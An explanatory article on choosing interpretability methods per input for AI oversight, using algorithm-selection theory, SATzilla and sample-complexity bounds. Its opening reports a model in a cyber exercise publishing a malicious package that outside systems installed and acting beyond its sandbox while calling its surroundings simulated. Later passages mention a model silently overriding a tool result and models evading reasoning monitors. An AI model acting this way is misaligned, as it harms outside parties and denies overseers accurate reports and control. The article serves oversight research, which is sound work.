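# Choosing an Interpretability Method for Each Input in AI Oversight

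## Explanation methods and the choice an overseer faces

Interpretability methods are techniques for explaining why an AI model produced a given output. Black-box methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box methods also read or change its weights or its activations, which are the lists of numbers a neural network computes at each layer. People who test and monitor AI models now have many such methods, and two methods applied to the same output often give different explanations. One possible remedy is a selector, a rule usually learned from past cases that picks, for each input, the method whose explanation is most likely to be faithful, meaning true to what actually caused the output. Researchers don't yet know whether a selector can beat the simpler policy of always using the method with the best average record.

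A 2026 incident shows how much the choice of explanation method can matter. A cybersecurity exercise tasked the language model Claude Mythos 5 with breaking into a fictional company. The prompt said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the model connected. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relied on those statements in July 2026 when it described this and two similar incidents as closer to operational failures.

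In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that used several other methods. One was the natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which turns activations into English descriptions. The model explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 points in the transcript, and at 44 of them (19%) the NLA text described something real. At one of these points, the model wrote that it had reached a simulated Stripe checkout, while the NLA text described a real Stripe payment page loading. An overseer who believes the written reasoning will only repair the network settings, but that would not fix the problem the NLA text suggests, which is that the model attacks outsiders while half-suspecting that they exist.

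Anthropic withdrew its July reading, conceding that it had rested "solely on what Claude said it believed". It treated the NLA output as only weak evidence, because NLAs make things up, and it also edited the transcript and reran the model from chosen points. When it added signs of a real network at one decision point, the model noted that its target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it acted outside its sandbox in about 45% either way. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is a sensible reason, but researchers' experience doesn't establish which method was right about this transcript.

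### The methods

Feature attribution gives each part of an input (a word, a pixel, a column in a table) a number for how far it pushed the output up or down. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words, and records the model's output on each. It then fits a simple model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Formally, this simple model is the explanation g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where f is the model under study, L measures how badly g matches f in the neighbourhood πₓ of the input x, and Ω(g) measures how complicated g is.

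Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, average a feature's effect over every possible set of the other features, so that the attributions add up to the output being explained. A computer can check all 2⁷ = 128 combinations of seven features, but for a long prompt it has to sample them, as the popular tool KernelSHAP does. Integrated gradients needs access to the model's internals. It moves in small steps from a blank baseline input to the real one and adds up how sensitive the output is to each feature along the way.

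Most of the white-box tools that matter for language models start from activations. The logit lens takes an activation from a middle layer, treats it as if it came from the last layer, and shows which words the model would then be most likely to produce. Sparse autoencoders break an activation into a small number of learned features, some of which match recognisable concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Attribution graphs estimate how strongly such features caused a particular output. In steering, the researcher intervenes by adding a vector to the activations and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

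Activation oracles answer questions about a model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of language models to accept activations as input alongside text, using about a million examples with known answers. A researcher can insert activations from the model being audited and ask the oracle what secret that model is keeping. The wording of the question can skew the answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their own oracles and found that rewording the question moved scores by as much as ten percentage points.

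An NLA describes an activation without being asked a question. One language model writes a short description of the activation, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards the pair for a close match. Training does not reward the description for being true, and descriptions tend to get themes right and details wrong. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a specific chronicle that the text never mentions.

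The last method is written chain of thought, the reasoning a model produces before its answer. It is the easiest of these to read. It can also shape what the model does next, whereas an NLA's description comes afterwards and has no effect on the model. But the stated steps may not be the ones that produced the answer, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out, and OpenAI warned in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra models could, under adversarial conditions, evade monitors that read their reasoning.

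Overseers already use these tools side by side. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, lists activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features in a single alignment assessment. A portfolio is a fixed set of methods like this one, from which a person or an automated system must choose.

### Faithful, plausible, stable

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what caused the output. Ribeiro and colleagues asked for local faithfulness, which means the explanation must match the model's behaviour near the input in question but need not match it elsewhere. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation sounds. A reader who has only the explanation can judge its plausibility but not its faithfulness.

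Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how much worse a judge does with an explanation than with the transcript. For roughly 95 conversations with each of two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, a generator wrote a short true account of the conversation and then fluent false versions with one or two details changed. A language model judge had to rank the true account above the false ones. On a scale where 0% means no better than with shuffled evidence and 100% means a perfect ranking, the judge scored between 92% and 100% with the transcript. With the NLA explanation instead, it scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. It scored at most 7% with the logit lens and 19% with an activation oracle's answer, though the oracle was asked only one generic question, which probably lowered its score.

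That was the easy case, because anyone can check such facts against the conversation. Denamganaï also tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which cannot be determined from the transcript. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, found this information in them, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint.

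These two models are fairly small, and the method is improving. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims and let NLAs draw on several layers and positions at once, though they also found that long training can hurt some auditing uses. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that under the standard training recipe, explanations become more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also contain more unsupported detail. An NLA can therefore improve on one measure while getting worse on another. This matters for any selector, because nobody observes faithfulness directly and a selector has to learn from a proxy score.

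Stability is a separate property, which *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) calls robustness and defines as giving similar explanations for similar inputs. It can also mean giving the same explanation each time the method is run on the same input. Stability is comparatively easy to measure, but a method's stability doesn't show that its explanations are true. A method that returned the same explanation for every input would be perfectly stable but useless.

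### The disagreement problem

The phrase comes from Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, a study of feature attribution that predates most of the tools above. They began by interviewing 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists counted it as disagreement when methods gave different top features, ranked those features differently, or gave them opposite signs. Nearly all (24 of 25) thought the raw importance values could not be compared across methods.

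Krishna and colleagues turned those complaints into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common; stricter ones also require the same rank or the same sign. They compared six attribution methods on four datasets and eight predictive models. On a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset with seven features for each criminal defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On a news classifier, most pairs placed fewer than one in ten of the top words at the same rank. On images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which both work on patches of an image, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input), which both work on single pixels.

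In a separate online study of how people settle such conflicts, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction. When participants saw disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option and Gradient×Input, a simpler gradient method, 7.0% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition, which is a test of plausibility. Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreement in their own work, half relied on personal rules of thumb, 36% had no way of resolving it, and 14% proposed measuring fidelity. The study's much-quoted figure, that 86% resolve disagreement arbitrarily or not at all, combines the first two groups, which total 12 people.

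*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) raises a serious objection to reading much into these disagreements. It argues that attribution methods often compute different quantities, so agreement between them would be surprising. It recommends that before reporting a conflict, an analyst check that both methods explain the same output at the same level of detail, compare their baselines and their ways of removing features, and measure the approximation error in each. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as substantive. Much of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues counted would probably not remain. The problem is worse for language models, where one tool lists words and another writes paragraphs. When two methods answer different questions, an overseer who chooses between them is partly choosing which question to ask.

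Disagreement between explanation methods does not by itself show which explanation is bad. Silva (2025), in *Visual Analytics for Guiding Feature Attribution Method Selection*, compared the level of disagreement on tabular data with two measures of explanation quality and found no correlation. However, the methods disagreed most on inputs where the model performed worse. Disagreement may therefore be a sign that the model is performing poorly on an input, which gives some support to the view in *XALIGN* (2026) that analysts should treat disagreement as a source of insight into the model.

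### Four responses

An overseer with conflicting explanations can use one method everywhere, choose afresh for each input, combine the explanations, or abstain.

Using one method everywhere is predictable and takes few resources, and it is the baseline a selector has to beat. The usual argument against it is a 2022 theoretical result by Han and colleagues, which *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) summarises as showing that no single attribution method can approximate model behaviour faithfully in every case. This leaves room for a selector, but building one requires a way to tell from the input which method will fail on it.

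The idea of choosing an explanation method for each input dates back to at least 2016, when Ribeiro and colleagues noted that LIME can estimate its own faithfulness around an input and that this estimate could help select among several families of explanation. They left that selection to future work. The freedom to choose can also be misused. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) observes that even a single method can produce several explanations for the same model and input, so whoever chooses among them can pick one that suits their purposes.

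Explanations can be combined by a kind of averaging. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) merges several explanations through their rankings. That works for lists of features but has no obvious equivalent for paragraphs of text, where combining usually means using one explanation to corroborate another. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA text suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph, built by quite different means, also showed a precomputed answer outweighing the tool's result. The NLA text supplied the hypothesis, and the attribution graph, which takes more work to produce, tested it.

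Abstention means giving no explanation, or passing the case to a person or to a check that uses more resources. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a technique that samples several answers from an oracle and keeps only those that agree often enough. Agreement is a form of stability, so requiring it can filter out guesses but will let through an error that the oracle makes every time.

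### Input, question or model

Claims that the best method varies are common, but they conflate three things it could vary with: the input, the question, and the audited model as a whole. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) draws part of this distinction for attribution, separating studies that compare methods on a fixed model from its own design, which applies a fixed method to different models.

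Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that researchers had trained to keep a secret. Among earlier white-box methods, those based on the logit lens did best at recovering a forbidden word and a hidden encoded instruction, while those based on sparse autoencoders did best at revealing what the model had inferred about the user's gender. An overseer could choose among these methods with a short lookup table instead of a learned selector. The oracle beat the best earlier white-box method on all three tasks, by 21% to 4% on the forbidden word and 59% to 52% on the encoded instruction. If one method is best on every task, the overseer may not need to select at all, although at 21% the oracle still fails often on the forbidden word, and another method might catch some of those failures.

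How well an interpretability method works also depends strongly on how researchers trained the audited model and on which layer the method reads, according to *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). In a 16-layer model, the logit lens gave almost no signal above noise at layer 7 and far more at layers 14 and 15. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the reverse with NLAs. An NLA trained on a layer just before a model's midpoint revealed the model's hidden motive, while those trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not. A portfolio for language models therefore has to list each method together with its layer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) adds that an oracle can fail to report particular concepts even when they are present in the activations.

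An overseer who picks a method per model decides once and can spend weeks on the choice, but one who picks per input must decide again for every output, usually with no known right answer to learn from. Evidence that methods differ between models or between questions is therefore weak evidence for a per-input selector. Stronger evidence would come from holding the audited model and the question fixed and testing whether a selector, on inputs it has not seen, chooses more faithful explanations than the single best method produces. Very few studies have made that comparison for interpretability tools on language models. In the study that named the disagreement problem, the closest thing to a modern language model was a small news classifier.

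## What algorithm-selection theory says about choosing per input

Computer scientists have studied per-input choice since the 1970s under the name algorithm selection. Most of their work concerns programs for hard combinatorial problems such as satisfiability (SAT), where a program must determine whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. One correct program may take seconds on a formula while another takes hours, and the order may reverse on the next formula. Most of the theory also applies when explanation methods replace programs and faithfulness replaces speed. An overseer can use it to work out when a selector could beat the single best method, and roughly how many scored examples the selector would need for training.

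### Rice's problem

John Rice set out the algorithm-selection problem in 1976, and researchers still use his version, for instance in *Using Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Algorithm Selection in Constraint Optimisation* (2026). It consists of a set of inputs I, a portfolio of methods 𝒜, and a performance measure m(i, a), which measures how well method a does on input i. A selector s assigns a method s(i) to every input i. *Algorithm Selection*, a page by the research network COSEAL, adds a distribution D over inputs. The aim is to find the selector that optimises the expected value of m(i, s(i)) when i is drawn from D. For an overseer, i is a prompt together with the audited model's output, m is a faithfulness score on which higher is better, and D is the mix of prompts the model meets in use.

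Researchers judge a selector against two reference points. The single best method is the one with the highest average of m over all inputs. The virtual best method is a hypothetical perfect selector. *Algorithm Selection on a Meta Level* (Tornede, Gehring and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the rule that picks, for each input, the method with the best expected performance on that input. Using expected performance matters for methods that involve chance, such as natural-language autoencoders, which sample their text. If a researcher runs every method once and uses the highest score on each input as the virtual best score, lucky runs inflate that score, and part of the apparent gap between the single best and virtual best methods is noise that no selector could recover.

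The usual yardstick is the gap closed:

(selector's average − single best's average) ÷ (virtual best's average − single best's average).

The fraction of the gap closed is 1 if the selector chooses perfectly, 0 if it only matches the single best method, and negative if it does worse. *Towards Meta-Algorithm Selection* (Tornede, Wever and Hüllermeier, 2020) tested seven selectors on a standard collection of benchmarks, and several did worse than the single best program on at least one benchmark. In one case the fraction was −0.58.

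*Automated Algorithm Selection* (Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues, 2018) describes parallel portfolios, which run every SAT program at once and stop as soon as one solves the problem. This gets close to the virtual best without a selector. It takes more computing power but no prediction, because it is clear when a program has found a solution. Explanation methods give no such signal, so an overseer who runs five of them still has to choose among five explanations. A good selector is therefore more valuable for explanations than for SAT, but a bad one is also harder to notice.

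### Building a selector

The training data is a table with a row for each past input, a column for each method, and the score m(i, a) in each cell. The selector also needs features, which are numbers it can compute from a new input before it chooses a method. For a SAT formula, these include the numbers of variables and clauses. For a language model, they might be the length of the prompt, the probability the model gave its answer, or a measurement of its activations.

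One common design predicts a score for every method and picks the method with the highest prediction. *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection* (Gupta and Roughgarden, 2015) describes SATzilla, an early success of this kind. Its developers trained one model for each of seven SAT programs to predict the program's running time from features of the formula, such as its size and measurements from short trial searches. Given a new formula, SATzilla ran the program with the lowest predicted time.

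Another design treats the choice as a classification problem, labeling each training input with the method that performed best on it. This is simple, but it ignores how much better that method was, so a near tie counts as much as a large difference. A later version of SATzilla kept this information by training a separate classifier for every pair of programs, giving more weight to mistakes that lose more performance, and letting the classifiers vote. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 for five methods to 190 for twenty. Other selectors build no explicit model and simply look up the most similar inputs in the training table and use whatever worked on those.

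Kerschke and colleagues give two conditions for a large gain over the single best method. First, the methods must complement each other, so that different methods do best on different inputs and those that do best on some inputs do quite badly on others. Second, the selector needs features that indicate which method suits the input and take little computation relative to what the selector saves. *Frugal Algorithm Selection* (2024) notes that the objective has to include the computation used to extract features. This rules out some features that could otherwise help choose an explanation method. For example, disagreement between methods may well be informative, but an overseer can only measure it after running several of them.

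### A worked example

Suppose the audited model recalls the answers to half of its questions from memory and works out the other half step by step, and an outsider can't easily tell which it did. The overseer has two explanation methods, A and B, with these average faithfulness scores:

| Policy | Recalled answers | Worked-out answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Always B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
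| Perfect choice | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

A is the single best method, and perfect choice would score 0.10 higher. Suppose a selector identifies the type of answer correctly with probability q, and uses A when it detects recall and B otherwise. It averages 0.9q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 0.4q on recalled answers and 0.8q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.6 + 0.2q on worked-out answers. Its average over both types is 0.55 + 0.3q.

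This exceeds 0.75, the score from always using A, only when q is above 2/3. A selector that is right 60% of the time does better than chance but scores 0.73, so the overseer would do better to always use A. At q = 0.8 the selector scores 0.79, which closes 40% of the gap. That gain of 0.04 would disappear if the penalty for computing the features were also 0.04 on the same scale.

Weak complementarity reduces the possible gain from selection and raises the accuracy the selector needs. If B scored 0.65 on worked-out answers instead of 0.8, the gap would shrink from 0.10 to 0.025, and the selector would have to be right 89% of the time to break even.

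Accuracy is also the wrong thing to maximise, because the two kinds of mistake lose different amounts. Choosing B for a recalled answer loses 0.4, while choosing A for a worked-out answer loses 0.2. A selector that identifies every recalled answer but only 40% of the worked-out ones is right 70% of the time, yet it scores 0.79, the same as the selector that is right 80% of the time on both. Designs that predict scores or weight mistakes by how much they lose therefore have an advantage over plain classification.

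In theory, a selector that predicts scores also never has to do worse than the single best method. When the features point to a worked-out answer and are right with probability q, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.3q for A and 0.5 + 0.3q for B, so B is better only if q is above 2/3. With less reliable features, a selector that predicted these scores correctly would always choose A and match the single best method. When a score-predicting selector does worse, its predictions were wrong for the inputs it received, usually because it learned from too few examples or from the wrong ones.

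### No free lunch for explanation methods

Papers on algorithm selection often explain complementarity by Wolpert and Macready's no-free-lunch theorem, under which no search algorithm outperforms all others across all possible objective functions. *Using Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Algorithm Selection in Constraint Optimisation* gives this explanation too. Kerschke and colleagues consider it a mistake, because the theorem strictly applies only when arbitrary functions can occur, and the problems people actually want to solve have compact descriptions that rule most functions out. The theorem would also be an odd basis for selection, because a selector is itself an algorithm and couldn't outperform the others if the theorem held. Researchers have to measure whether the methods in a portfolio complement each other on real inputs.

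Explanation methods have a no-free-lunch theorem of their own, which people often cite against using one method everywhere. It comes from Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, and it rests on a framework they call local function approximation. The framework builds on LIME's idea of fitting a simple model g to the model f around an input x₀. A neighbourhood Z is a recipe for random changes ξ to x₀, such as adding a little noise to each feature or deleting features at random. G is the class of simple models allowed, usually linear ones, and ℓ is the loss on a changed input. The explanation is the member of G with the smallest expected loss over the neighbourhood:

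g* = argmin over g in G of E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)], with ξ drawn from Z.

Han and colleagues proved that eight popular attribution methods fit this formula and differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss. For example, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients both match the model's gradients but use different neighbourhoods. LIME and KernelSHAP both match the model's outputs but weight combinations of features differently.

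The theorem also uses d(f, G), the largest error that even the best model in G must make somewhere in the input space. If any explanation g* has an error of at most ε throughout some neighbourhood of x₀, then there is another neighbourhood of x₀ in which g* has an error of at least d(f, G).

For example, let f(x) = x² for x between 0 and 3, let G be the set of straight lines, and let the error be the absolute difference. Near x₀ = 1, the tangent 2x − 1 is a good explanation, with an error of only 0.01 at x = 1.1. At x = 3, the tangent gives 5 but the true value is 9, an error of 4. Even the best straight line is off by 1.125 somewhere in this range, so d(f, G) = 1.125.

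The proof likewise takes the input where g* is most wrong and uses the line segment from x₀ to that input as the new neighbourhood. The largest error of g* on this segment is then its largest error anywhere, which is at least d(f, G) by the definition of d. The argument works for any type of model or data, except when f already belongs to G, such as a linear model with linear explanations. Then d(f, G) is zero, and one explanation can be right everywhere.

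This result is modest because the new neighbourhood may extend far from x₀ and include changes that no overseer cares about. The bound also concerns only the worst point, so the average error across the neighbourhood could still be small.

More importantly for a selector, the theorem fixes the input and varies the set of changes to it that the explanation has to predict. In Rice's terms, each such set, or neighbourhood, is a different measure m, so the theorem shows that the best method can depend on m. Justifying a selector would require showing that the best method depends on the input i when m is held fixed, and that easily computed features reveal how, and the theorem shows neither. If anything, it weighs against using a selector, since Han and colleagues observe that once the neighbourhood is specified, the best explanation is the one their formula gives for it. An overseer who always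 wants to know what happens when words are removed from the prompt could therefore choose the matching method once and use it for every input.

Their experiment fits this reading. They trained a neural network with three hidden layers to predict life expectancy from 20 health and economic features of a country, and explained its predictions for 100 test cases. They then altered the features that each method ranked as least important, which should barely change the prediction if the method is good. When they set those features to zero, the best methods were LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and Gradient×Input. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best. The best methods therefore depended on the type of test, which the overseer knows in advance.

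They therefore recommend choosing a method by type of data. For continuous features they recommend methods that add continuous noise, because when the model is linear these methods return its weights, whereas LIME and KernelSHAP return the weights multiplied by the input. For binary features they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion. For other discrete data, which would include words from a vocabulary, they suggest designing a new method, because none of the eight makes general discrete changes.

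Explanation quality may still vary by input in ways the theorem doesn't describe. Real tools estimate the ideal explanation from a limited number of altered inputs, and Han and colleagues warn that LIME can overfit to them. The estimate may be good on some prompts and poor on others, and a selector could perhaps learn where each tool's estimate is poor. The framework also covers only methods that produce a simple model g. A paragraph from a natural-language autoencoder isn't such a model unless someone first turns it into predictions about altered prompts, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to the newer tools for language models.

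### Portfolio size and overfitting

Adding a method to the portfolio cannot lower the virtual best, but it may lower what a learned selector achieves, because the selector has one more way to be wrong. *Generalization in portfolio-based algorithm selection* (Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik, 2020) analyses how serious this problem is by studying the generalisation error, which is the difference between a selector's average score on its N training inputs and its expected score on new ones.

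Their setting is specific. Training and new inputs are independent draws from the same distribution, and scores lie between 0 and some maximum H. The portfolio consists of κ settings of one numerical parameter of an algorithm. On any given input, performance is a step function of that parameter with at most t steps. Finally, the training data serves both to choose the κ settings and to train the selector. Under these assumptions the generalisation error is at most about

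H × √((d̄ + κ log t) / N),

leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. Here d̄ measures how flexibly the selector can divide inputs among the methods. Balcan and colleagues also proved that the error can be as large as about H × √((d̄ + κ) / N), so in the worst case a large portfolio leads to overfitting even when the selector is very simple. This lower bound concerns the worst selector in the class under consideration, and the one that training actually picks may do better.

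In the construction behind the lower bound, the overfitting comes from choosing what goes into the portfolio. All the selectors sort inputs into the same κ groups, so there is nothing to learn about the sorting. But each group has two candidate settings, which gives 2^κ possible portfolios, enough to produce any pattern of successes and failures on κ suitably chosen inputs.

An overseer who uses a fixed list of ready-made explanation tools avoids that problem. But interpretability tools have settings too, such as the layer to read, the wording of the question to an activation oracle and the number of samples to draw. Anyone who tunes these settings on the same scored inputs that train the selector is learning the portfolio, and so has the same problem again. The formula may not carry over exactly, because it depends on the step-function assumption, which fits many optimisation algorithms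 but may not hold for faithfulness scores.

Fixing the portfolio reduces the effect of its size but doesn't remove it, because many selectors contain a separate predictor for each method. For a selector with linear predictors over k features and κ methods, d̄ grows in proportion to k × κ. With 140 features, the selector has 1,400 weights to learn for 10 methods and 2,800 for 20.

Balcan and colleagues tested the trade-off on integer programs, which are optimisation problems whose variables must be whole numbers. They used CPLEX, a commercial solver that splits each problem into a tree of smaller ones, and varied a parameter that controls which variable it splits on. A smaller tree is better. Each problem was to choose the winning bids in an auction where bidders can bid on bundles of goods, and half the problems came from each of two generators.

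The researchers built the portfolio greedily from 1,000 problems, starting with the best single setting and then repeatedly adding the one that most improved the portfolio. They then trained a random forest for each setting to predict tree size from 140 features. With 200,000 training problems, results on new problems kept improving as the portfolio grew to ten settings, although the gap between training and test results steadily widened. With training sets of 100 and 1,000 problems, they extended the portfolio to 20 settings, and results on new problems got worse beyond a certain portfolio size. Greedy construction probably contributes to this pattern because it adds the most useful settings first, so each later setting offers less benefit but still gives the selector another chance to choose badly.

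Scored explanations are far harder to get than solved integer programs, so an overseer is likely to be closer to the 1,000 end of that range than the 200,000 end.

### How many scored inputs a selector needs

For a fixed portfolio there is a more elementary bound that gives actual numbers. Let S be the set of all selectors the overseer is willing to consider, |S| their number, and suppose scores lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every selector in S has a generalisation error of at most

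√((ln|S| + ln(2/δ)) / (2N)).

*Generalization Bound*, a set of lecture notes by Goel (2025), gives the proof in two steps. For a single selector fixed in advance, the probability that its average score over N random inputs differs from the true value by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2Nε²), by Hoeffding's inequality. Adding up this limit over all |S| selectors limits the probability that any of them is off by that much. Setting the total equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound. *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes* (Sutherland, 2025) explains why the first step isn't enough. The overseer picks the selector because it did well on the training inputs, so its scores on those inputs are no longer a fair sample.

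Suppose the features sort inputs into 10 kinds, and the selector assigns one of 5 methods to each kind. There are 5¹⁰ such selectors, nearly ten million, so ln|S| is about 16.1. With 1,000 scored inputs and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.10. With 20 methods instead of 5, it rises to about 0.13.

| Methods | Kinds of input | Bound with 1,000 scored inputs | Scored inputs for a bound of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
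| 2 | 2 | 0.05 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.10 | 4,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.13 | 6,700 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.13 | 7,200 |

In the worked example, the gap between the single best method and perfect choice was 0.10. With 5 methods and 10 kinds of input, a selector that averaged 0.85 on its 1,000 training inputs could average only 0.75 on new ones, the same as using method A for every input. With 20 methods, the uncertainty is larger than the gap.

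Comparing selectors with each other is harder still. Training scores may understate the best selector in S and overstate the chosen one, so the chosen one can trail the best by up to twice the bound, as Goel shows. If the best selector in S reaches 0.85, a bound of 0.05 guarantees only that the chosen one reaches at least 0.75, which is no worse than A. With 5 methods and 10 kinds of input, this guarantee requires about 4,000 scored inputs, or 20,000 scored explanations, because every method must be scored on every input. Guaranteeing that the chosen selector closes half the gap between A and the best selector requires four times as many.

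The table also shows that doubling the number of kinds increases the scored data needed slightly more than quadrupling the number of methods does, because ln|S| equals the number of kinds multiplied by the logarithm of the number of methods. Gupta and Roughgarden proved more generally that the complexity of the learning problem grows at most linearly with the number of distinct feature values. An overseer short of scored data should therefore be more reluctant to split inputs into finer kinds than to try another method.

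These figures are worst-case guarantees, and a selector will often do better. In the two-method example with perfectly recognisable types, 1,000 inputs give about 500 of each type, and the overseer can compare the two methods' average scores within each type. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that B's lead of 0.2 on worked-out answers fails to show up in 500 scored inputs is below one in 20,000. Splitting the same data into ten kinds leaves about 100 inputs for each, and this bound rises to 13.5% for each kind where the top two methods differ by 0.2. Selection is hard to learn when the differences between methods are small and spread over many kinds of input.

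The elementary bound is close to useless for large selectors. Sutherland calculates that, for a 100-megabyte neural network, it would require about 28 billion examples to guarantee even a loose error of 0.2 with 50% confidence. The calculation treats two networks that differ in one tiny weight as unrelated, even though they make nearly the same choices. *Sample Complexity of Algorithm Selection Using Neural Networks* (Cheng, Khalife and colleagues, 2024) derives bounds that depend on the network's structure instead. It also cites a 2022 result by Balcan and others that some classes of selectors are so flexible that no amount of data is enough to learn from them. A language model that reads the whole transcript and picks a tool is a very flexible selector, so any argument for using one would have to be based on tests.

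Such a test needs fairly few inputs. If the overseer trains the selector on one set of inputs and scores it on fresh ones, there is only one selector to check, so ln|S| is zero. With 1,000 fresh inputs, the bound is about 0.04, however many methods are in the portfolio. That is tight enough to expose serious overfitting, but the entire gain at q = 0.8 is also about 0.04, so confirming a gain of that size would take a larger test.

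Two techniques can get more out of limited data. *Frugal Algorithm Selection* uses active learning, in which the training procedure chooses the inputs that seem most worth scoring, but inputs chosen this way are no longer a random sample, so the bound above doesn't cover them. *Unlock the Power of Algorithm Features* (2024) describes methods by features as well as inputs, so that what the selector learns about one tool can inform its predictions for similar ones. Its theoretical analysis finds the most benefit when there are many algorithms, so the technique could suit a portfolio that lists the same tool at a dozen layers. The selector would need terms that combine input and method features, because a predictor that only adds a contribution from each would rank the methods identically on every input.

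### When new inputs differ from the training inputs

All of these guarantees assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. *Impact of Training Instance Selection on Automated Algorithm Selection Models* (2024) calls this an important bottleneck, because in practical optimisation people often don't know what distribution of problems they will face. *Unlock the Power of Algorithm Features* proves an error bound that grows as the two distributions become more different.

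A shift in the mix of questions can make a selector worse than having none, even if its accuracy stays the same. In the worked example, suppose the selector still identifies the type of answer 80% of the time, but 90% of new questions have recalled answers, up from half in training. The selector averages 0.82 on recalled answers and 0.76 on worked-out ones, or about 0.81 overall. Always using A now gives 0.87, which is clearly better. Perfect choice would give 0.89, so choosing per input could add at most 0.02. In training, the same selector closed 40% of the gap between always using A and perfect choice.

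Overseers of language models are likely to face a shift of this kind. Trustworthy scores are easiest to obtain on models that researchers have trained to have a known hidden behaviour, because the researchers know what the right explanation should mention. A selector trained on such models would then have to choose explanations for ordinary models, where the bounds offer no guarantee.

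## Results from algorithm portfolios and language-model routers

Selectors have the longest record in SAT solving. SATzilla, built at the University of British Columbia, first entered the international SAT Competition in 2003 and had won medals there by 2007. Since about 2023, developers have applied the same idea to language models with routers that send each query to one of several models. In both fields, good selectors beat the single best option on inputs like those they trained on, but they often lose that advantage on new kinds of input.

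### SATzilla

Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011), in *SATzilla*, describe how they built the 2007 version. They collected 4,811 formulas from earlier competitions, ran seven SAT programs on each with a limit of 1,200 seconds, and dropped the formulas that none of the seven solved, about a third of the total. For each program they then fitted an equation that predicts its running time t from a formula's features x:

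log t ≈ w · φ(x)

Here φ(x) contains selected features and products of pairs of features. The weights w come from ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. When a run hit the 1,200-second limit, its true time was known only to be longer than that. Xu and colleagues filled in those times with the equation's estimates, refitted the equation, and repeated this until the estimates converged.

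Given a new formula, SATzilla goes through four steps:

1. It runs one or two fast programs for a few seconds, in case the formula is easy.
2. If they fail, it computes 48 features, such as the ratio of clauses to variables. If this takes more than 60 seconds, SATzilla gives up on choosing and runs a fixed backup program.
3. It predicts each program's running time. Satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas follow different patterns, so SATzilla has an equation for each kind and weights the two predictions by how likely the formula is to be satisfiable.
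4. It runs the program with the lowest predicted time, or the next one on the list if that program crashes.

SATzilla won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze in the 2007 competition, which had more than 30 entrants. On Xu and colleagues' own mixed test set, it took 159 seconds on average, compared with 389 for its best component program. It was more than three times as fast as the best component on random formulas but only about 23% faster on industrial ones, where computing the features took longest and hit the 60-second limit 15.5% of the time.

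Part of the gain on random formulas came from one of the quick programs in step 1 rather than from selection. This program was not among the seven candidates, and within two seconds it solved 29% of the random formulas that reached it. Xu and colleagues also found that a smaller portfolio could do better, because their predictions were imperfect. The version for random formulas kept only three of the seven programs.

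### ASlib and the selection competitions

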